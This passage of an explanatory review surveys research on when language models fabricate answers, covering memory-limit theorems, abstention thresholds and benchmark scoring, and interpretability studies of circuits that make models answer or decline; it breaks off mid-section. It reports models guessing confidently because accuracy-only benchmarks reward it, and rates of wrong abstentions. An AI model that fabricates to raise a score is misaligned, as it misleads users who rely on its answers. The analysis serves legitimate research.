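A system that only accepts or rejects statements can reduce false acceptances by rejecting more facts. Guo and Li calculate the minimum memory needed for every combination of false acceptance and false rejection rates. Changing the acceptance threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. In an unlimited universe of possible statements, the system would need infinite memory to eliminate false acceptances, unless it rejected everything.

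Experiments came close to these predictions. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the models gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones. Separating the two sets of scores took about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same errors. The excess was 14–22% when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, on random 13-digit numbers and on real book numbers (ISBNs). In both cases they trained the models on strings labelled true or false, which teaches them to recognise facts more directly than ordinary pretraining does.

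The theorem may help explain why models invent references to works that appear many times in their training data. A model may still lack the memory to tell the titles of these works from plausible imitations. Testing this would require knowing how many bits a commercial model uses to store such facts. Guo and Li argue that the number is much smaller than the parameter count suggests, because general skills compete for the same capacity and training discourages pure memorisation.

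### What the proofs say about when

A proof that errors exist can fail to show where they occur. The diagonal method finds an error by running the model on a question and then declaring its answer false, which does not help someone check whether a birthday is right. Xu and colleagues use limits on computing time to derive a list of risky tasks, such as writing out all $2^n$ strings of length $n$ in a two-letter alphabet. A model that runs in polynomial time cannot do this when $n$ is large enough. But recalling a birthday takes hardly any computation, and they acknowledge that their theory does not cover errors on problems within a model's capabilities.

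In the generation game, "when" refers to the point in training after which errors stop. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this point exists, but the program generally has no way to determine whether training has passed it. The tree built by Panigrahi and colleagues is an exception, because errors there can occur only when a pool runs out. That precision comes from a structure they designed, and nobody has found its counterpart in ordinary text.

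Guo and Li's theorem implies that, with 8 bits per fact, one unused telephone number in 256 passes as one in use, but the formula does not show which ones. A passing number's score does not indicate whether the number is in use, so someone checking a single answer cannot rely on the score, though that method looks promising.

Abstaining also changes what the proofs establish. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, even though their formal definition counts its silence as an error. In Guo and Li's setting, a system that rejects every statement never accepts a false one and needs no memory. In the generation game, a program cannot stay silent, but it can output only a narrow set of safe strings. A useful model has to answer some questions and decline others. No theorem here shows that it must fabricate when it does answer, but the proofs also provide no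 way to identify which questions it must decline to avoid fabrication.

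## The incentive view: a model guesses when guessing pays

On the incentive account, a model should answer a question only if its chance of being right is high enough, given how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. Kalai and colleagues use this rule to explain why fabrication persists through the training that follows pretraining. Most tests of language models give points for lucky guesses and nothing for admitting ignorance, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

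### The threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs $L$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L .$$

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is therefore better on average when $p - (1-p)L$ is greater than 0, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} .$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when the penalty for an error is 1 point, because on average it gains 0.6 points and loses 0.4. With the same chance of being right, it should abstain when the penalty is 3 points, because it would lose 1.2 points on average, more than the 0.6 it gains.

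| Penalty for an error ($L$) | Threshold | Expected score at 60% | Expected score for a blind guess at a birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −0.995 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −8.97 |

The first row is accuracy-only scoring, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error or an abstention. Its threshold is zero, so even a date picked at random is worth giving. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer, because an abstention always scores 0 and at least one plausible answer has some chance of scoring 1.

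C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs into categories and may reject an unclear one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which the penalty is $c$ for rejecting an input and 1 for an error, and the machine should name a category only if its probability is above $1-c$. The two forms are equivalent. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining scores 1 point less and an error scores $1+L$ less. Dividing both by $1+L$ sets the error penalty to 1 and gives $c = 1/(1+L)$, so $1-c = L/(1+L)$.

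Chow also showed that a machine's error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects inputs at each threshold, without marking its answers. Suppose that raising the threshold from 75% to 76% makes a machine reject another 2% of its inputs. If its probabilities are accurate, it would have got about a quarter of those wrong, so its error rate falls by about half a percentage point.

### What the benchmarks pay for

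Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, where a code fix either passes the tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but even its rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains fabrications.

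Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much this can hide. Kalai and colleagues compare them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each with one verifiable answer. The first three rows below are their figures, and the last three apply different penalties to those figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
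| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher on accuracy. It answered 51 more questions in every hundred than the newer model and got two more right. A penalty of 0.04 points per error would erase its lead. The newer model still answered too often for a penalty of 1, since it was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, below the threshold of 50%.

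Kalai and colleagues argue that adding one good test of fabrication to the existing ones would change little, because abstaining would still lower a model's score on every accuracy-only benchmark where some of its guesses would have been right. They contrast this with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which developers can fix with a single test because dropping the word does not lower the model's score on anything else. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

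### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to penalize errors and state the penalty in each question's instructions, which they call an open rubric. The instructions might be to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. Some exams for people have long worked this way, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT.

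Specialised tests of fabrication already commonly penalised errors, but their instructions usually did not state the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model is best in general, because a cautious model scores better if the penalty is high and a bold one scores better if it is low. If the instructions state the penalty, the best policy at every level is to answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The model does not have to report a percentage, and the check works even though the same fact can be worded in many ways.

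In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They scored the models with and without a stated penalty for wrong answers, and with and without a consistency check that abstains when two answers to a question disagree. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

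A developer who looks only at accuracy would discard such a check, because it also removes right answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its replies and scatters the other 40% over many different wrong answers. Two replies then agree only if both are right, which happens 36% of the time. The check lowers the expected score from 0.6 to 0.36 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but raises it from −0.6 to 0.36 if there is a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer. The check is much less effective when the model repeats one mistake. If the other 40% of replies all give the same wrong answer, two replies agree on it 16% of the time, and the score with a penalty of 3 rises only to −0.12.

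### How far current models differ

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models independently, runs a benchmark that does penalise guessing. The benchmark, described in the firm's *AA-Omniscience* (2025), covers more than 40 topics. A model gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer, which corresponds to $L = 1$ and a threshold of 50%. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which varied widely among the leading models in autumn 2026. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

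These figures are easy to misread. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}} ,$$

which leaves the questions that the model got right out of the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. Lucky guesses do not appear in it at all.

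Accuracy and the hallucination rate together determine how many of a model's answers are wrong. For the three models from 2025, both figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark. For Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current version, the percentage of wrong answers is its accuracy (79%) minus its net score (67), which is right answers minus wrong ones. The last column leaves out partial answers.

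| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than a third of GPT-5's hallucination rate, yet about the same share of the answers each model gave were false. Haiku declined far more often, but it also knew much less. Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, though there are now few of those. Its row comes from a revised question set that dropped many questions that had become too easy, so the improvement over 2025 is probably larger than the table shows.

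At least one prominent scoreboard has begun to make the change that Kalai and colleagues asked for. In the overall ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this benchmark carries 10% of the weight and "non-hallucination" another 5%. With this combination, an additional right answer can lower a model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions or partial answers in every hundred. If non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, these results contribute 10.04 points to the ranking. If one abstention became a right answer, the 12 errors would be 12 of 20 responses that weren't right, instead of 12 of 21. The hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and the contribution would fall to 10.00. The simple net score doesn't have this flaw, because every additional right answer raises it by one.

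The credit for abstaining also affects when a model should guess. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing and gives a point for each correct one. An abstention earns one point, and a reply about the wrong subject earns nothing. A model should therefore attempt the question if it would get more than one of the three facts right on average. This threshold of about a third still favours a good deal of guessing.

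### Training a model to hold back

Developers could use the same scoring in training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the average more likely. Suppose a model writes ten replies, of which three are right, two are wrong and five are abstentions, so 60% of its attempted answers are right. The table gives each reply's score relative to the average of the ten.

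| Reply | Number | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| Abstained | 5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

With no penalty, training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a false answer. A penalty of 1 still discourages abstaining, though less, because 60% is above the threshold of 50%. A penalty of 3 makes abstaining more likely. The threshold follows from the scores, so nobody has to program it in.

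Right answers score above average under all three schemes, so a model may just learn the answers to its training questions. It will abstain appropriately on new questions only if training has linked "I don't know" to something inside the network that tracks how likely an answer is to be right. Stating different penalties in different training prompts might also teach the model to adjust its threshold for answering when asked.

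The evidence that this happens is indirect. In the December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala proposed a scoring scheme of this kind for post-training but described the work as entirely theoretical. Successive releases show that developers can reduce guessing substantially. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If the new model had declined questions at random, it would have lost right answers along with wrong ones, but it may also know more than its predecessor, which would hide that loss. The lower rate also doesn't show what change in training produced it. Better evidence would come from a single model that abstains more as the stated penalty rises, and whose accuracy on the questions it still attempts stays above each threshold.

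### What the rule needs and what it leaves out

Chow's rule is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where it estimates an 80% chance of being right. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3, the model will answer, since 80% is above the 75% threshold, and it will lose 0.6 points per question on average. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates are faulty, a single threshold no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections, and separate thresholds for different categories can do better. By analogy, a language model that is overconfident about case law but not about geography would need a higher threshold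 for case law.

This objection is weaker than it sounds, because applying the rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold the probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision when the threshold is 80%. Kalai and colleagues add that judging confidence in an answer can be much easier than answering correctly. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current AA-Omniscience page, at 8%. This fits the argument, though a model can also achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question.

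Ordinary users seldom state a penalty for a wrong answer. Someone settling a bet and someone checking a drug dose may type the same question, and the model has to apply some default confidence threshold to both. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in practice, and that this varies too much between tasks and users to build into a general benchmark. In medicine or law, someone would also need the authority to set the penalty.

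The scoring also treats every reply as right, wrong or an abstention. But a model could say only that Kalai was born in the autumn, or ask which Kalai the user means. For longer replies, the decision to answer can also depend on whether the grader scores each statement or the whole reply. If a biography contains ten independent statements, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. At a penalty of 3, each statement clears the threshold but the biography as a whole does not.

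Even with a known penalty and accurate probabilities, the formula gives only when a model should answer, which may differ from when it does. Chatbots aren't scored during a conversation, so scoring can affect a reply only through training or through instructions in the prompt. Competing developers also face largely the same public benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to 59%, so those benchmarks cannot by themselves explain how much a particular model guesses. The rate can also vary within one model. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed wrongly on 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly at medium reasoning effort, and on 11% at high effort. Explaining such a difference requires looking at how the network comes to answer or abstain.

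## The internal-circuit view: the choice is made before the first word

Researchers who take the internal-circuit view look for the parts of a network that push it towards answering or abstaining, and study which of them prevail on a given question. They think the choice is usually made by the time the network finishes reading the question.

### A refusal that is on by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced this choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small chat model. They worked with features, patterns of internal activity that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as a sport or a first name. For each question, they mapped how features strengthened or weakened one another to produce the first token of the reply.

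The researchers tested the model on which sport Michael Batkin plays. As a plain text predictor, it completed a sentence about Batkin with "pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. Sport-related features raised the scores of sports' names, but a stronger group, which the researchers called "can't answer" features, raised the score of the apology. Features that are active in any conversation with a user switch this group on directly, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly.

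A familiar name turns off the refusal. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "basketball".

To check that these features caused the replies, the researchers changed their strength. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes led to replies that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

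They then used the same method on a fabrication they had not induced. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing these features heavily enough made the model decline to answer instead. It had declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but strengthening the known-answer features made it invent a paper for him too.

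The refusal therefore seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, even though the question is about a particular fact concerning the person or thing named. A model is most likely to fabricate when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. This may help explain why models invent references so readily, because the author or topic in the request is often familiar even when the titles are not.

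The evidence has gaps. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question did not produce a refusal. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also chose cases where their method worked, and in many others it gave no satisfactory explanation.

### Recognising a name in Gemma

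In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found similar signals in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to express each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each direction by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. The directions that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and the best of them worked for all four kinds of entity. For example, one direction was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine",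 and another on the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

Adding a multiple of one of these directions to the residual stream, a technique called steering, changed whether the model answered or declined. Without steering, the smaller Gemma model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined nearly all of them when the unknown-entity direction was added, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The known-entity direction had a weaker effect, but adding it could still cause a fabrication. The model first declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but gave 1 August 1994 after steering. Effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

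The autoencoders learned these directions from the base model, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that pretraining already produces a familiarity signal, which later training connects to refusing. The signal also affects recall. In prompts about known entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made certain attention heads give less weight to the entity's name. These heads normally carry facts about the entity to the position where the answer begins, so the signal can both encourage a refusal and make the fact harder to retrieve.

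### Familiarity without abstention

A model can answer a question about an unfamiliar name even when its internal state marks the name as unfamiliar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, examined the internal states of twelve instruction-tuned models at the last token of questions about Polish people and places, 1,200 real and 240 invented. In all four model families, a simple classifier could separate real names from invented ones using these states. But only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. Qwen3-14B always answered, and it was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of the entities.

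Brzezinka changed how often Gemma-4-12B refused by steering it along a single familiarity direction. Making well-known entities seem unfamiliar to the network raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%, while making unknown entities seem familiar lowered it from 73% to zero. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tests how well models recognise people's names, found a similar division, with one cluster of models that often decline and another that always produces a confident biography.

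This view helps explain differences between models that public benchmarks could not. Two models may detect unfamiliar names equally well but guess at very different rates, because later training linked that detection to refusing in only one of them.

### The commit-abstain margin

Finding a signal does not show how the network weighs it against everything that favours an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measure the balance directly. They divide the vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set $\mathcal{A}$ has 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "I", "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". The commitment set $\mathcal{C}$ has all the others. If $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ after question $x$, the commit-abstain margin is

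$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x).$$

With greedy decoding, the model begins an answer when the margin is positive and an abstention when it is negative. In the three-token birthday example, "03" had a logit of 2.0 and "I" had a logit of 0.0, so the margin was 2.0.

Under the softmax, a margin of $\Delta$ means that the top answer token is $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable as the top abstention token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its top answer token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstention token.

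Since the layers of a network contribute to the residual stream by addition, the margin splits into a sum:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (u_{c^*} - u_{a^*}) \cdot c_k(x).$$

The vector $c_k$ is what component $k$ (an attention head or a feed-forward block) adds to the stream. The vectors $u_{c^*}$ and $u_{a^*}$ convert the final state into the logits of the top answer token and the top abstention token, and $\kappa$ is the contribution from the input itself and from constants. A positive $v_k$ pushes the model toward answering.

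Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers. The vector for "03" is (2, 0), the vector for "I" is (0, 1), and $\kappa$ is zero. The difference between the two vectors is (2, −1), so a component with output $(a, b)$ contributes $2a - b$.

| Component | Adds to the stream | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention head | (1.0, 0.0) | +2.0 |
| Early feed-forward block | (0.5, 0.2) | +0.8 |
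| Late attention head | (0.0, 1.5) | −1.5 |
| Total | (1.5, 1.7) | +1.3 |

The final state gives "03" a logit of 3.0 and "I" a logit of 1.7, so the difference is again 1.3. The model produces a date even though one head pushes toward abstaining. Doubling that head's contribution would lower the difference to −0.2, and the model would abstain.

### Finding the components that matter

A component that adds the same amount on every question can make a large contribution without affecting the choice. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attached a gate to each of about 80 candidate components per model. Each gate multiplies its component's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They froze the model's weights and trained the gates, rewarding a higher margin on answerable questions and a lower one on unanswerable questions.

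They then continued the training in two versions, one with a constant pressure to open every gate and one with a constant pressure to close them. Gates that made no difference to the task opened or closed according to the pressure. They labelled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. They call these components together the Commit-Abstain Circuit. They repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it received the same label in at least eight.

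They did this for ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions came from three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions in KUQ concern topics such as unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

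The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began as an answer and then changed course. On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. It also favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, so the models separated the two kinds of question imperfectly rather than simply being biased towards answering.

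The circuits were small, with a median of 5.2% of a model's components (range 2.0% to 11.8%). The sum of the circuit's contributions alone had the same sign as the full margin in 88% of cases.

### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen and colleagues tracked the margin's running total from the first layer to the last. It rose towards answering through the first 80% of the network, whether or not the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to change the outcome.

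Llama 3.2 3B, for example, answered an open research question about monitoring people with multiple sclerosis with a confident "Yes". A single feed-forward block, about two thirds of the way through the network, contributed +8.3 to the margin. Later blocks reduced it, including one in the last layer that contributed −2.7, but the final margin was still +7.9.

Another of their examples does not follow this pattern. Ministral 3B received a passage about a Scottish election and a question with a false premise, and it answered. The twenty largest contributions from its circuit added up to −5.2, which should have been enough for an abstention. But the final margin was +1.4, so the rest of the network must have contributed about +6.6. The push towards answering came mainly from components the gates had not picked out.

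The labels can also mislead, because they depend on a comparison. Training tends to open a gate when the component's average contribution to the margin is higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and to close it when the contribution is lower. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it favours answering both. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it discourages answering only when the question is unanswerable, as a good safeguard against fabrication should.

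The results of removing each group from the network suggest that this matters in practice.

| Components removed | Questions that switched from abstaining to answering | Questions that switched from answering to abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

Removing the "commitment-promoting" components made the models answer more, not less. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, whereas removing the other group had little effect on this separation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment-promoting components carry most of the information about which questions have answers. The running totals are therefore stronger evidence for early commitment and late correction than the positions of the labelled components, although the positions also support that account. By 70% of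 the way through the network, an average of 2.5 commitment-promoting components had appeared for each abstention-promoting one, though in Gemma 3 4B the ratio was only 1.2.

Amplifying the components had effects that matched their names more closely. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised wrong abstentions from 32% to 42%. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting components reduced wrong abstentions to 21%, but raised wrong answers to 42%.

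Amplifying the commitment-promoting components by a factor of 1,000 cut wrong abstentions to below 1%, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components by the same factor still left wrong answers at 26%. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so an enormous contribution from one component makes all the others negligible to later layers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention-promoting components can correct a decision but are too weak to guarantee an abstention by themselves.

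The method of counting answers may exaggerate this difference. It counts any first token outside the list of 17 as a commitment, so gibberish from a badly disrupted network would usually count as an answer. Amplifying a component a thousandfold puts the network in a state far from any it normally reaches, and removing dozens of components may also disrupt it.

### A policy trained on the circuit

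If adding the contributions together loses information, a program that reads them individually should make better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of each model's circuit, using half the questions, and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 69.2% |
| Same kind of network, randomly chosen components outside the circuit | 69.4% |
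| HaMI, a trained detector that reads whole internal states | 79.2% |
| Network trained on the circuit | 81.4% |

The second row shows that the choice of components matters. HaMI is the fairest comparison because it was also trained on labelled questions, and the circuit beats it by about two percentage points. The trained policy also beat the sign of the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets not used in its training. The method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

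Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions, as wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, and the overall accuracy implies that the share of these that the models answered anyway fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The policy makes the models considerably more useful, but it prevents only about one in six of their unsupported answers.

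### Directions for abstaining

Models also decline questions for reasons other than ignorance. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compare three reasons for declining: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in a single detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that does not exist. For each reason, they computed an "abstention direction" by averaging the network's internal state over the questions it should decline, subtracting the average over the questions it should answer, and scaling the difference to length one.

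In Qwen3-4B, adding one of these directions in the middle layers generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect. A direction for one kind of abstention could also affect another kind. When asked who played Susie Trenton, a character who does not exist, the unmodified model reasoned that it recalled nobody of that name. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who does not exist either. Itai and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce excessive abstention could weaken a model's safety behaviour. Their example suggests that making a model less ready to refuse harmful requests may also make it fabricate more.

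How much the two kinds of refusal share depends on how researchers measure it. Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and for harmful requests, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. That is small but well above chance, since random directions in a space of this size typically come within about 0.02 of zero. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. They used questions with nearly the same topic and wording for both kinds of refusal, such as asking for the phone number of a fictional person and of a real one, and reported the layer where the overlap was greatest. Itai and colleagues compared trivia questions with harmful instructions, at the layers where steering worked best. The closer match between the prompts probably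 accounts for much of the difference.

The overlap is also lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise safety refusals, and it identified refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. When they trained one on refusals from ignorance instead, its accuracy on safety refusals was only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

In these studies, the signals appear earlier in the network than the late correction that Nguyen and colleagues describe. The overlap in Son and colleagues' models peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network, and steering worked best in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The early signals and the late correction are compatible if the network represents a reason to abstain in its middle layers but converts it into a higher score for "I" or "Unfortunately" only near the end. Until then, the signal would not appear in the margin's running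 total.

### How far the evidence reaches

It is unclear whether models start out favouring refusing or answering. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusing is the default, and a familiar name has to switch it off. In the ten open models, the running total favours answering until late in the network, and abstaining requires a correction. Differences in post-training could explain the two patterns. So could the difference in methods, since a "can't answer" feature can be active for many layers before it directly affects the logits.

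All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the best current models usually reason at length before they answer. The first token of such a reply begins the reasoning, so a margin measured there is weak evidence about the eventual answer. The effects of steering, however, seem to carry over to reasoning. When Itai and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with and without its reasoning mode, the effects followed nearly the same pattern across layers (correlation of about 0.94).

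A more serious limit for the margin is that Nguyen and colleagues tested it on questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The question of Adam Kalai's birthday does have an answer, which the model lacks. The wording of a question about the future or an unsolved problem often shows that it has no answer, but the wording of a birthday question gives no such clue. The trained policy was right on 92% of the KUQ questions, but on only 75% of those in SQuAD 2.0 and 77% of those in MuSiQue, where it had to compare the question with a text. Nguyen and colleagues state that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions, so they leave open whether a model that gets such a question wrong also represents the right answer.

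Ferrando and colleagues came closer to the birthday case. They took questions about films, cities and songs that a small Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, and looked for a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best one also responded to phrases such as "reasons unknown" in ordinary text. Given a random wrong answer and a random right answer, it was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using it to flag errors would still misclassify many individual answers.

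The sum of contributions is an approximation. The network rescales its final state before computing the logits, and the calculation treats the scaling factor as fixed, although changing any component would change it. The sum also counts only each component's direct effect. If an early head causes a later block to add −2 to the margin, the −2 is attributed entirely to the later block. The gates avoid this problem because they act on the running network, so the evidence that a component matters is firmer than the estimate of how much it contributes.

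Even an exact sum would describe the choice without explaining why training produced it. A margin of +1.3 could result from post-training that rewarded guessing, too few examples of refusal, or a familiarity signal triggered by a different person named Kalai. The confidence threshold in the incentive account depends on the penalty for an error and the chance of being right, but the formula for the margin includes neither. To connect the two accounts, researchers could train copies of one model with different error penalties and see which contributions to the margin change.

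## The tipping-point view: attention drifts until the answer turns false

The commit-abstain margin concerns the first token of a reply, but some replies begin well and go wrong later. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have derived a formula for the number of good tokens a model will produce before the first bad one. Of the five accounts, theirs most directly addresses when a model will fabricate.

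### Attention as a weighted average

In *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson (2025) began by showing that the mathematics of a single attention head matches that of interacting spins, the tiny magnets physicists use to model materials. Readers can follow the mechanism without knowing the physics.

Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that one can draw as an arrow. The dot product of two vectors, written $P \cdot G$, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is large when the arrows are long and point in similar directions. At each step the head takes the dot product of the latest token with every token in the text so far, including itself. A softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to one, which the head uses to average the tokens' vectors. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average. That token joins the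 text, and the head repeats the calculation.

Huo and Johnson then divide the possible continuations into a good group and a bad group, and represent each with a single vector, $G$ or $B$. In their first example, the prompt is "THEY ARE" and each group is one word, "GOOD" or "EVIL". A group can also stand for many sentences with similar meanings.

### Counting the good tokens

The formula appeared later the same month. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, give the number of good tokens before the shift as

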